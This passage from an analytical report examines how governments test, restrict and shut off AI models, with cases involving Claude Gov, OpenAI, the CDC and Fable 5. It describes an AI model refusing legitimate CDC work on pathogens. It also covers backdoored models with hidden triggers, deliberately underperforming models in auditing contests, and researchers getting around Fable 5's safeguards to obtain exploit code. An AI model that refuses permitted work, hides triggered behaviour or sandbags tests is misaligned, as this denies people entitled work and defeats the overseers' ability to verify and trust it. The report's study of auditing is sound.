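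CrowdStrike corrected the mismatch and made Falcon check the length of the list before reading from it. Before the failure, it had released this kind of file without stages. It now sends each new file to a small test group and then to larger groups in turn, pausing after each so that engineers can look for crashes or false alarms and reverse the update if they find any. Customers can choose when and where they receive the files.

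An army or a power company could ask for the same arrangement with a model, but staged updates help only if the first group's work resembles everyone else's. A headquarters that uses a model mainly to draft correspondence would not discover that the new version confuses targets with friendly units. A decline at one task is also harder to notice than a crash, because the model keeps producing fluent summaries. Engineers may see nothing wrong unless someone checks those summaries against the original reports.

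Customers can avoid an accident like CrowdStrike's by refusing automatic updates, but then, like users of a static copy, they keep any existing faults. If such a fault becomes known, an adversary could try to write messages that trigger it. Delay would also have carried a risk for CrowdStrike's customers, because the company had designed this type of rule to detect new attack techniques. Concern about delay also led FedRAMP to propose its lighter rules. It complained that the old approval process created a "devastating bottleneck" that slowed the government's adoption of new cloud technology.

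How long to wait therefore depends on the fault and on whether the customer can work around it. If ordinary software can copy the locations straight from the report, the staff can take a month to test the update. If nothing outside the model can prevent the error, the old version may be more dangerous than a partly tested new one. The customer and the vendor can also agree in advance which changes need a full round of tests.

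### What clean tests can prove

If the new version passes every test, the customer's staff can use the rule of three to estimate an upper limit on its failure rate. If each of *n* tests has the same probability *p* of failing, independently of the others, the chance that they all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a customer that sees no failures can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

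If 3,000 tests produce no bad summaries, the upper limit on the error rate is 0.1%. An army that produces 20,000 summaries a month could still get up to 20 bad ones. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million tests with no bad summaries. Someone also has to judge the results, which would take 250 hours for 3,000 summaries at five minutes each.

The tests have to be independent. Kaplan wrote 30 questions on each of two traits and worded each one six ways, for 180 prompts per trait. If those were 180 independent tests, the rule of three would put the limit at 1.7%. But a model that answers one wording correctly will probably answer the others correctly too, so Kaplan counts all six wordings of a question as one test. That leaves 30 tests per trait and raises the limit to 10%. For the same reason, a test set with thousands of near-copies of the same few reports gives much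 less assurance than its size suggests.

The rule also applies only to conditions like those in the tests. If the army draws its 3,000 reports from last year's exercises, a clean result does not show how the system will handle reports from a new theater, in another language or under jamming. CrowdStrike's earlier files had likewise caused no failures, but under conditions in which the fault could not appear.

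In the extreme case, a model may have a hidden trigger, a phrase or circumstance that sets off behavior it never otherwise shows. Such a model would usually pass ordinary tests, which is why the government's lawyers could argue that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" version. If the trigger occurs in one report in 100,000, a random sample of 3,000 reports has only about a 3% chance of including it. The failure rate averaged over all reports would be below 0.1%, consistent with the rule, but the model would fail whenever the trigger appeared, and anyone who knew the trigger could make it appear when they chose.

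A model may also behave differently when a question looks like a test. Kaplan checked for this and found as much change on the most test-like questions as on the others, but could not rule out this effect. Using real reports as test material reduces the problem but requires testers to handle classified text.

A customer that receives the weights can compare digital fingerprints to confirm that the file it installs is the one it tested. A match rules out a substitution after testing, but the file may have contained hidden behavior from the start.

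### Looking for hidden behavior

To measure how well auditors can find hidden behavior, researchers prepare models with a hidden behavior and give them to people or programs that don't know what it is. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) prepared 56 models, each with one of 14 concerning behaviors, such as a secret loyalty to a country or a habit of flattering users. The models usually did not disclose the behavior when asked. An AI agent then questioned each model and tried to identify its behavior.

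The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. That tool had another model write many varied openings of a text, which the suspect model then continued. Tools for inspecting a model's internal workings helped less, and even the best tools lost most of their advantage on the models hardest to audit.

The scoring was generous because the agent made ten guesses at the end of each attempt and needed only one to be correct. Every model also had a hidden behavior, so the experiment could not measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a model without one. But the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger auditor might do better.

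The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested for false accusations. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest over five models, two of which deliberately underperformed in tests. The other three were sound but had odd habits, such as using too many double negatives. A team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to work out which was which. They could question the models freely and measure activity inside them, but could not train them. They caught one of the two underperformers, missed the other and wrongly accused all three sound models.

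The team then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and this time it got two of the five right. Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average. The contest shows that a capable team with weeks of work and access to the model's internals can still get most of its answers wrong, but five models and one team are too few to estimate how often auditors succeed in general. The opposing team had also set out to defeat the auditors, as a hostile supplier might.

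Searching for a trigger is a narrower task, and tools have done better at it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that relies on memorization. A model with a planted trigger tends to memorize the examples that taught it the behavior, so the scanner prompts the model until it reproduces fragments of them. The scanner then ranks suspicious phrases by how they affect the model's internal activity and answers. Microsoft reports that this worked on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, with few false alarms, but gives no detection rate.

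The scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, such as the same sentence every time. Microsoft warns that the scanner works less well when the response varies, and that it may miss some kinds of trigger altogether. This is a serious limit for the army, because a trigger that slightly alters a summary is more dangerous to it than one that makes the model repeat an obvious phrase.

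Another method analyzes a model's weights without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, applied it to fine-tuned models and found part of the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary cases. However, both underlying models have fewer than 400 million weights, so the result may not carry over to a model that an army would use for intelligence work.

A search can also end with a strong suspicion and no proof. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) includes a test on a 7-billion-parameter model whose trigger contains the word "deployment". The method ranked several phrases about deployment highest, but none of them set off the hidden behavior. An auditor who did not already know about the trigger would have had to decide whether to reject the model on that evidence.

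The methods a customer can use depend on how it receives the model. Microsoft's scanner needs the model's files, so it cannot check a model that the customer reaches only over a network. Such a customer can do little more than ask the model questions. The agent in *AuditBench* did this and succeeded in about a third of its attempts. On a classified network, someone on the customer's side of the connection has the files, but the customer may need the vendor's permission to analyze them. The tests of Claude Gov that the district court described rely on prompts and answers.

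Removing a hidden behavior is sometimes easier than detecting it. In the UK contest, training on a single correctly answered test question restored the full performance of every model that had been holding back. The training did not reliably identify those models, because it sometimes improved the others too. It may not remove triggers, since Microsoft notes that several kinds of safety training failed to do so in earlier research by Anthropic. A customer with the weights and a license to train could still apply it as a precaution, but would then have to repeat the acceptance tests on the retrained model.

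## Built-in refusals and contractual limits on use

A vendor can also openly limit how a model is used. It can train the model to decline certain requests, deliver it with software that blocks others, and have the customer agree not to use it for certain purposes. None of these limits requires access to the system after delivery, so they can remain in place after the vendor has lost all connection to the model.

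### How a customer can remove a limit

A trained refusal is part of the weights. Anthropic has disabled Claude from making biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, according to the opinion of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The company also trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a set of general principles that include respect for individual privacy and political freedom. The effect of a ban on one subject is fairly easy to predict, but the effect of a principle is harder to predict because the model has to apply it to requests that its trainers never considered. An intelligence officer who asks for a profile of a foreign politician can't be sure how much that politician's privacy will affect the model's answer.

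Fine-tuning can weaken built-in refusals, but only a customer with the weights and permission to train them can do it without the vendor's help. Other customers can reword the request or add a standing instruction that explains who the users are and why they need the answer. That may be enough if the model refused for lack of context. If it isn't, the customer has to ask the vendor for a different model or buy one elsewhere.

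A safety layer is software separate from the model, so whoever operates it can loosen it or turn it off without changing the model. When the vendor hosts the system, the customer has to ask the vendor to do this. An integrator or customer that runs the system can do it themselves, though their license may require them to leave the safety layer on. Claude Gov has little to turn off, because its monitor only records risk scores.

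A usage policy involves no software. The customer can negotiate it away, or break it and risk a dispute. Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work took effect through agreements with the partner companies whose platforms carry Claude. By January 2026 it was looser than the commercial policy and allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, according to the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

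Vendors can also change their usage policies. OpenAI's terms banned "military and warfare" use until about 2024, and Google dropped its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance a year later, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). A customer or citizen who relies on a company's published policy as a safeguard should check whether a contract prevents the company from changing it.

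### The refusals at the CDC

In the best-documented case of a built-in limit obstructing government work, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ran into refusals in 2025 because it had the commercial version of Claude, not Claude Gov. CDC staff routinely have reason to ask about dangerous pathogens, a subject on which a chatbot for the general public has to be cautious. It is unclear from the court's account whether the model itself declined or a filter stopped the request.

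The CDC's problem arose because its product had limits suited to other users, not because anyone had interfered with a running system. Anthropic took some time to fix the problem. In an email to the Pentagon during negotiations that ran from December 2025 to March 2026, the company described it as "almost resolved".

The government's lawyers later cited the incident repeatedly as one reason the Pentagon had lost trust in Anthropic. The court for the Northern District of California gave the incident almost no weight. The court noted that nothing in the record showed that the CDC was unhappy with the solution, and that the government had no articulable basis for believing Anthropic had ever tried to interfere with military operations.

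The D.C. Circuit took refusals much more seriously. The majority wrote in its opening summary that Anthropic's restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and counted this in favor of excluding the company. The summary does not name the CDC, but the only such case the California court described was the CDC's.

The courts applied different statutes. The California judge asked whether Anthropic might turn to covert sabotage, and an open refusal that the company helped to fix is poor evidence of that. The D.C. Circuit applied a broader law, and CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On that reading, a well-meant refusal counts as much as a hostile one. When Anthropic argued that it has no kill switch, the majority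 replied that the company shapes Claude through training in each new version and that the Pentagon cannot use models that "remain trapped in amber", as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports.

The incident is good evidence that built-in limits can block legitimate work, but much weaker evidence about the Pentagon's own copies, which were different models. Anthropic's head of public sector declared that, apart from the argument over usage restrictions, government customers had given only positive feedback on Claude's performance. He was speaking for the company, but the government did not dispute his statement.

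### The "any lawful use" directive

In his AI strategy memorandum of January 9, 2026, which also set the goal of fielding new models within 30 days, Hegseth told officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every department contract for AI services. The instruction appeared under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Officials had 180 days, or until early July, to add the provision, according to ASIS International's *Anthropic Refusal*.

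The Pentagon had made this demand before the memorandum. In fall 2025 it told Anthropic to accept such a term before Claude could join GenAI.mil, the department's platform for everyday AI tools. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare, which led to its break with the Pentagon. Hegseth also warned the company that he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry for national defense, to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

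An "any lawful use" term removes any part of the usage policy that is stricter than the law, but it does not change the model's weights. A vendor could sign the term and still deliver a model that refuses lawful requests, since permitting every lawful use is not obviously a promise that the model will perform every lawful task. A buyer that also wants that promise has to make it a contract requirement and test whether the model meets it.

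The term also leaves open who decides what is lawful. During an operation, the government's own lawyers will normally decide. A vendor that disagrees with them could go to court, but the contract would give it no separate ground for objecting.

### What OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI, Google and xAI all agreed to the term for GenAI.mil. Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* reports that Google and xAI removed some restrictions from the models themselves, while OpenAI at first offered the same ChatGPT that civilians use, with its standard guardrails. Gizmodo also reported that xAI and Google supplied tailored versions of their tools to the platform, which about 3 million military and civilian staff use.

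OpenAI described the safeguards on its GenAI.mil models as "supporting all lawful uses". That description is hard to reconcile with standard guardrails, since a public chatbot does not sort requests by whether they are lawful, and it refuses many that a soldier could lawfully make.

OpenAI reached a separate agreement for classified networks on February 27, 2026, as the Pentagon's relationship with Anthropic collapsed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the deal was consistent with the company's ban on domestic mass surveillance and its insistence that humans remain responsible for any use of force, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). OpenAI argued that its limits were easier to enforce than those in Anthropic's original contract. The model would run only in the cloud, not on devices in the field. OpenAI would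 run its safety stack, the filters and monitors around the model, at its own discretion, and some of its staff with security clearances would stay involved. The company also asked the Pentagon to offer every AI lab the same terms.

The technical part of this argument is sound. A company that controls the filters can block a request as it arrives, which Anthropic cannot do with Claude Gov. A model that runs only in the cloud also can't be used in weapons that must work without a network, although a drone with a working link could still take instructions from it. If OpenAI's description is accurate, the Pentagon let OpenAI keep more technical control than Anthropic ever had over the copies of Claude Gov on classified networks.

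It is harder to judge what OpenAI may do with that control. Critics immediately said the deal left room for mass surveillance, and within days OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed to add protections. They had not yet signed the new language when Axios published *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026). OpenAI published part of the new language, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026).

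The Intercept later obtained a contract document dated February 27 through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The government had blacked out the entire section headed "System Oversight", which might let OpenAI stop a use or only entitle it to a briefing. OpenAI told the outlet that its signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed the reported safety layer as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, but his company was a rival that had just lost the business.

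The same document provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, and help government employees install and use the system. They might see uses that staff at the company's headquarters could not. But their job under the clause is to assist, and secrecy rules would restrict what they could report to the company.

Much less is public about Google. It also made a follow-up agreement for classified networks, but the government had not released it by September 2026. The Google papers that were public by then contain no oversight section, though any such section may be in other documents.

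| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the model run? | On GenAI.mil, and on classified networks in the cloud only | On GenAI.mil, and on classified networks under a later agreement |
| Who controls the safety layers? | OpenAI, by its own account of the classified deal | Not public |
| Has the government had limits loosened? | It asked for fewer refusals, and OpenAI says it rejected the clause | Yes, some restrictions in the model itself, according to Semafor |
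| May the vendor object to a lawful use? | OpenAI names three barred uses, but the oversight section is secret | It accepted "all lawful use", and no right to object is public |

### "Minimal refusal rates"

*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, published by The Intercept on September 8, 2026, revealed the Pentagon's request for fewer refusals. A version of OpenAI's contract required the company to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which both sides signed on February 6, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to a contract version with the same number.

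OpenAI said the document was an early draft, that it had rejected the wording, and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and some days after that called the document "not the final version". A Pentagon spokesman then said the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. In the February 27 version, the government left the heading of the section on Mission Models visible but blacked out the text.

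OpenAI attributes the draft to the Pentagon, so it is undisputed that the department asked for the wording. Whether OpenAI accepted it remains unproven, though the unredacted contract would probably show this.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept that the phrase probably means "little or no safeguards". It could also mean, more modestly, that the model refuses fewer requests. The consumer version of ChatGPT declines to help prioritize targets for drone strikes, and an armed force can hardly use a model that refuses to help with its ordinary work. The CDC also needed a model that refused fewer requests.

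A target of "minimal refusal rates" doesn't distinguish good refusals from bad ones. Suppose a model declines 40 of 1,000 requests from a military staff, and reviewers find that 35 of the 40 declined requests were legitimate. A contract could require the vendor to eliminate those 35 refusals and keep the other five, but the target would reward it for eliminating all 40.

Three days after The Intercept's report, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described early use of "military-tuned" models on GenAI.mil. The officials did not explain what the tuning had changed, which may have been the models' refusals, their grasp of military vocabulary, or only their standing instructions. One official complained that work that took 20 minutes with Claude at home took four hours on government systems, where the tools could not build agents or reach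 an inbox. Those limits came from how the Pentagon had set up its platform, so a more compliant model would not have helped.

The Pentagon can also get around refusals by using several vendors. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the case against Anthropic, told reporters in September that the move off Claude was about 90% complete and that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. He worried that any single model might fall behind its competitors. A second model also gives an analyst an alternative when the first refuses a request, unless both vendors have trained their models to refuse the same things.

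On October 20, John Tenaglia, who directs Pentagon contracting policy, issued a memorandum to help the department's buyers ask about a model's built-in behavior. It supplies sample contract language and lists of documents to request from vendors, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. The memorandum carries out President Trump's order against "woke AI", which requires language models to be truthful and neutral and bars developers from deliberately building in "partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Tenaglia called compliance mandatory, though each part of the department can adapt the wording.

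The guidance concerns what a model tells its users, while the "any lawful use" term concerns what the government may do with it, but the two could still conflict. An official might call a refusal to help with surveillance an ideological judgment, and the vendor might call it a safety measure. Harper reports that the memorandum advises buyers to define key terms in the contract, which would be the place to settle this. The paperwork could also reveal a mismatch like the CDC's before purchase, at least if the seller is close to the developer, because the guidance warns that sellers further down the supply chain will usually know less.

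### Who should decide

Anthropic based its argument for keeping its two limits first on its knowledge of its own models. In an email to Michael on January 15, 2026, Amodei wrote that the proposals came from understanding "how these particular models behave", including their failure modes, and that Anthropic was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. In a public statement in February, Amodei called frontier AI systems "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", as Fortune (2026) reported.

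The facts largely support the technical claim about weapons. Language models can misjudge a situation, and the risk grows when they act with little supervision. The government did not contest this in the California case. The Pentagon tests each Claude model before using it, but a few thousand tests without a failure cannot rule out rare ones, and the developer has also observed the model during training. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" when the two sides met in February. OpenAI and Pentagon officials said in August that they did not want the models on GenAI.mil used for combat, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026).

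Knowing where a model fails gives a developer a strong reason to warn its customer, but a weaker reason to make the final decision about use, because the customer could read the same test results and accept the risk. This knowledge also goes out of date, so a ban based on the reliability of today's models should lapse, or at least be reviewed, when better models pass the relevant tests. The developer also has its own interests. Under their 2025 contracts, all four companies forecast the risks of their own products for the Pentagon, which Khlaaf called a conflict of interest.

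Amodei gave a different reason for the limit on surveillance. He argued that AI can assemble harmless-looking public data, such as location records and browsing histories, into a complete profile of any citizen, and that existing law was not written with this in mind. A developer knows better than most what its model can piece together, but it has no special authority on what the law should allow. If the law has fallen behind, it is up to Congress to update it.

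Hegseth replied that Anthropic wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", and that those decisions belong to elected leaders and their appointees. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, made the point more carefully for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group. Thayer accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argued that a vendor of critical AI creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses. Khlaaf, who distrusts military AI far more than Thayer does, also objects to private corporations making wartime decisions that are the duty of states.

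This reply is most persuasive about decisions made during an operation. Michael declared that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, a commander under attack might have had to wait for the company to answer. The Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage policy, but granting an exception by telephone would have been a way of applying that policy.

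The word "veto" describes the rest of the arrangement poorly. A limit in a contract exists only because the government, or a contractor working for it, has signed it. An elected government can accept a supplier's limits and later change its mind. The Pentagon used Claude under these limits for about two years and gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while they were in force. The Pentagon could end them by changing supplier, and Amodei offered to help with the move. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints a passage in which the D.C. Circuit majority, which ruled for the Pentagon, also saw the core of the dispute as contractual.

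### Enforcing a limit the vendor cannot see

Anthropic's limits were also weaker in practice than either side suggested. On the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, an American airstrike killed 120 schoolchildren. The military was using Claude in that campaign for work including identifying targets. The Intercept reports that Amodei, when asked whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in that strike, said he did not know.

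A vendor in this position depends on others, such as a partner company or a journalist, to tell it how its system is being used. In early 2026 an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation abroad. The company took no action, and Amodei told the Pentagon that it had no objection, but Michael still cited the question as a reason to doubt that the software would keep working. A vendor that enforces its policy by asking questions may therefore alarm the customer even when it finds nothing wrong.

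Even if the vendor found a breach, its first legal claim would probably be against the partner that agreed to the policy, and a lawsuit would not stop the model from running.

Trained refusals are the only limit that acts at the moment of use without the vendor's involvement. Fortune reported that Anthropic had built its two restrictions into Claude as well as into the contract, but the California court described the policy on Pentagon work as "a purely contractual limit" that the company cannot enforce by technical means. Both accounts can be true, because a model may decline a request that openly describes a forbidden use, but the text of a request seldom reveals one. If an analyst asks which addresses belong to a list of telephone numbers, the request doesn't show whether the owners are Americans or whether a judge has issued a warrant. If a system sends the model a photograph of a vehicle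 to identify, the request is the same whether or not an officer will review the answer before anyone fires.

Anthropic could train the model to refuse all such requests, but it would then fail at much permitted work, much as the commercial version did at the CDC. A refusal narrow enough to allow that work would miss most of the forbidden uses. A record of many requests over time would reveal more than any single request. The risk scores on Claude Gov are such a record, but Anthropic cannot see them.

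## Shutting a system off from outside

A supplier that runs a system on its own computers can enforce a limit more bluntly, by stopping service to the customer. It may also stop for reasons unrelated to the customer's conduct, such as a government order.

### How a supplier can stop a system it does not hold

The simplest method is to close the customer's account. If the model is hosted, the customer's software keeps sending requests but gets error messages back.

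Refusing authentication can stop software that runs on the customer's own machines. Many programs open only after a server confirms who the user is, and whoever runs that server can withhold the confirmation. People who are already logged in can often keep working until their session expires, so it may take hours for everyone to lose access.

Licenses and certificates can stop a system without anyone sending a command. A licensed program may read an expiry date from a file on the same machine, or periodically check with the supplier's server that the license is still valid. A security certificate is a digital file that authenticates a computer or program until a set date, after which other software rejects the certificate. In December 2018 a certificate expired in network software that Ericsson had supplied to mobile operators, and millions of customers of the British operator O2 lost their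 data service for about a day. The lapse was accidental, but a supplier in a dispute could let a certificate expire on purpose.

Suppliers can also limit service by location. A satellite network can refuse connections from terminals in a certain area, and a cloud company can block internet addresses in a certain country. A device with satellite navigation can check its position and stop working outside the permitted zone.

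Most of these methods fail against a system that has no connection to the supplier:

| Method | Effect on a disconnected system |
|---|---|
| Closing an account | None on a local copy |
| Refusing authentication | None, unless the system needs the supplier's server to start or to renew a login |
| Letting a license lapse | Stops the system if the software checks a date on the machine or requires periodic contact with a license server |
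| Letting a certificate lapse | Stops any part of the system that checks the certificate's date |
| Limiting service by place | None, unless the device checks its own position |

The supplier has to build all of these exceptions in before delivery. The software that loads a model's weights can contain a date check, although the weights themselves cannot expire. A customer can look for a date check by disconnecting a test copy and setting its clock forward a year. Withholding updates and support also works on disconnected systems, though slowly. Much of the fear of a "kill switch" in the F-35 fighter comes from this possibility.

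A vendor can also make a hosted service worse without shutting it off. According to Ng's *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* (2026), Anthropic at first weakened its model Claude Fable 5's answers for users it detected doing research on language models, without telling them. After protests, it agreed to disclose when it did this. Undisclosed weakening is harder for a customer to handle than a shut-off, because nothing prompts the customer to switch to a backup.

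### Claude Fable 5, June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they were the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organizations for defensive security work. The first users of Mythos, in April, were 12 technology and financial companies whose systems controlled critical US infrastructure (Herrera and Nolan, *The week that changed AI*, 2026).

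Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about this on June 11. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

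The two sides disagree about what happened next. An administration official told Axios that the government spent much of the early part of Friday, June 12, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that officials called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and did not explain the threat. A formal letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

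Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to obtain a license before providing either model abroad or to any "foreign person", and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The restriction covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, but not lawful permanent residents. The letter did not order a general shutdown, and Americans could legally have kept using both models.

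The government decided that foreigners should lose access to the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time and chose to comply by suspending everyone. A supplier can aim a shut-off only at categories that its systems record. Some weeks earlier, officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw Mythos from one global telecommunications company, and a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that it did so quickly. That request was much easier to carry out precisely, since the telecommunications company was a known customer.

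Users had almost no notice. At 9:26 p.m. Eastern time, Amazon's cloud service announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke both models "for all users in all regions", according to a copy of the notice in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). Fable 5 was gone by about 10 p.m. GitHub removed it from its programming assistant, Copilot, the same day (GitHub, 2026). Customers who had bought the model through another company therefore lost access too.

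Most users could switch to Anthropic's older models, which the order did not cover. GitHub directed its customers to Claude Opus 4.8 and two smaller models. For routine programming, the switch may have been only an inconvenience, but security teams had been using Mythos to find flaws before attackers did. More than a hundred technology and security executives asked the administration to lift the order, writing that it had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026).

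Reviews and testing can also delay a switch to another model. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised clients to check whether their validation procedures, promises to customers or rules on handling data required a review before they switched. It also warned that some business software automatically adopts the latest model, so a company might have depended on Fable 5 without choosing it. An armed force would have to run acceptance tests on a substitute, and could finish them in time only if it started before the shut-off.

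Access came back in stages. On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, including government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Their foreign employees could use it too. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organizations "at any time". The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day, after about 18 days without access, and promised to restore it on the large cloud platforms as soon as possible.

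When Fable 5 came back, it had a new filter that Anthropic had trained. Anthropic says the filter blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often than before during ordinary programming, and blocked requests go to Opus 4.8 instead. A customer that had tested Fable 5 in June would have had to test it again in July.

### Whether the order was justified

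David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, defended the order as a last resort. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents his account alongside Anthropic's. By his account, a trusted partner had shown that the model could help operate a cyber weapon, and Anthropic had refused either to fix the flaw or to withdraw the model. A source close to the company denied to Axios that Anthropic had refused to resolve the issue (*They screwed us*, 2026).

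Anthropic tested other models on the same material. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same exploit code. This is good evidence that Amazon's researchers had extracted nothing that attackers could not get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence that the safeguards were adequate, since someone might have used the same technique on a harder target. Anthropic responds that the technique allowed only routine defensive work that its filters had blocked as an extra precaution. A new filter eventually dealt with the technique. This was a far narrower remedy than cutting off every user, but it took more than two weeks to develop and agree on.

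The order's legal basis was also uncertain. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company that it needs an export license, with immediate effect and no public consultation. The regulation he cited concerns military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick wrote that the models might reach such users, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he did not explain what those users would do with the models.

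The harder legal problem is that a person who uses a hosted model receives only its answers, and US export rules have not traditionally covered foreigners' remote use of software. Rozenshtein notes that in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which would have been largely unnecessary if the rules already covered it. The government might argue that a rival can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. According to the Harvard essay, this argument is unconvincing because people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

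Anthropic objected publicly to the order but obeyed it the same evening. Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick what evidence the department had, what criteria it would use to restore access and who would decide, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). A lawsuit challenging the order followed on June 23, a week before the government lifted the controls. An order can therefore cut users off from a system for weeks even if it might fail in court.

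Foreign customers learned that their access depended on the US government as well as the vendor. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) called for European states to prioritize controlling such dependencies. Ng expects governments and businesses to invest more in open models, which no one else can shut off once they have a copy, though these models may be less capable.

### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

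In September 2025 Microsoft cut off a military customer on its own initiative, and much more selectively. The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call had jointly reported in August that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls from mass surveillance in Gaza and the West Bank.

Microsoft opened a review, and on September 25 its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled certain services to a unit of the Israeli defense ministry. He said it did so because Microsoft's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft had found evidence supporting parts of the newspaper's account, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. The company relied on its own business records, such as accounts and internal messages, and did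 not read the customer's data.

The Guardian reported that Microsoft informed Israeli officials late in the week before the announcement. But the unit had had reason to expect trouble since August. According to the newspaper, it moved as much as 8,000 terabytes of recordings out of the Dutch data center within days of the first article. Intelligence sources said it planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Israeli officials told reporters that Microsoft's decision did not harm the military's operations.

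Microsoft could be selective because it knew which subscriptions the unit used. It disabled specified storage and AI services and left others running, including the cybersecurity services it provides to Israel. Smith gave no date for restoring the disabled services. The shut-off ended Microsoft's part in the surveillance, but if the Guardian's sources were right, the recordings survived and the unit could continue with another supplier.

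In May, after an earlier review of the Israeli military's use of its products, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. It acknowledged that it could not see how customers used software on their own machines. Microsoft could act within weeks once it had evidence, but the decisive leads came from journalists with sources inside the unit and the company.

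### Starlink in Ukraine

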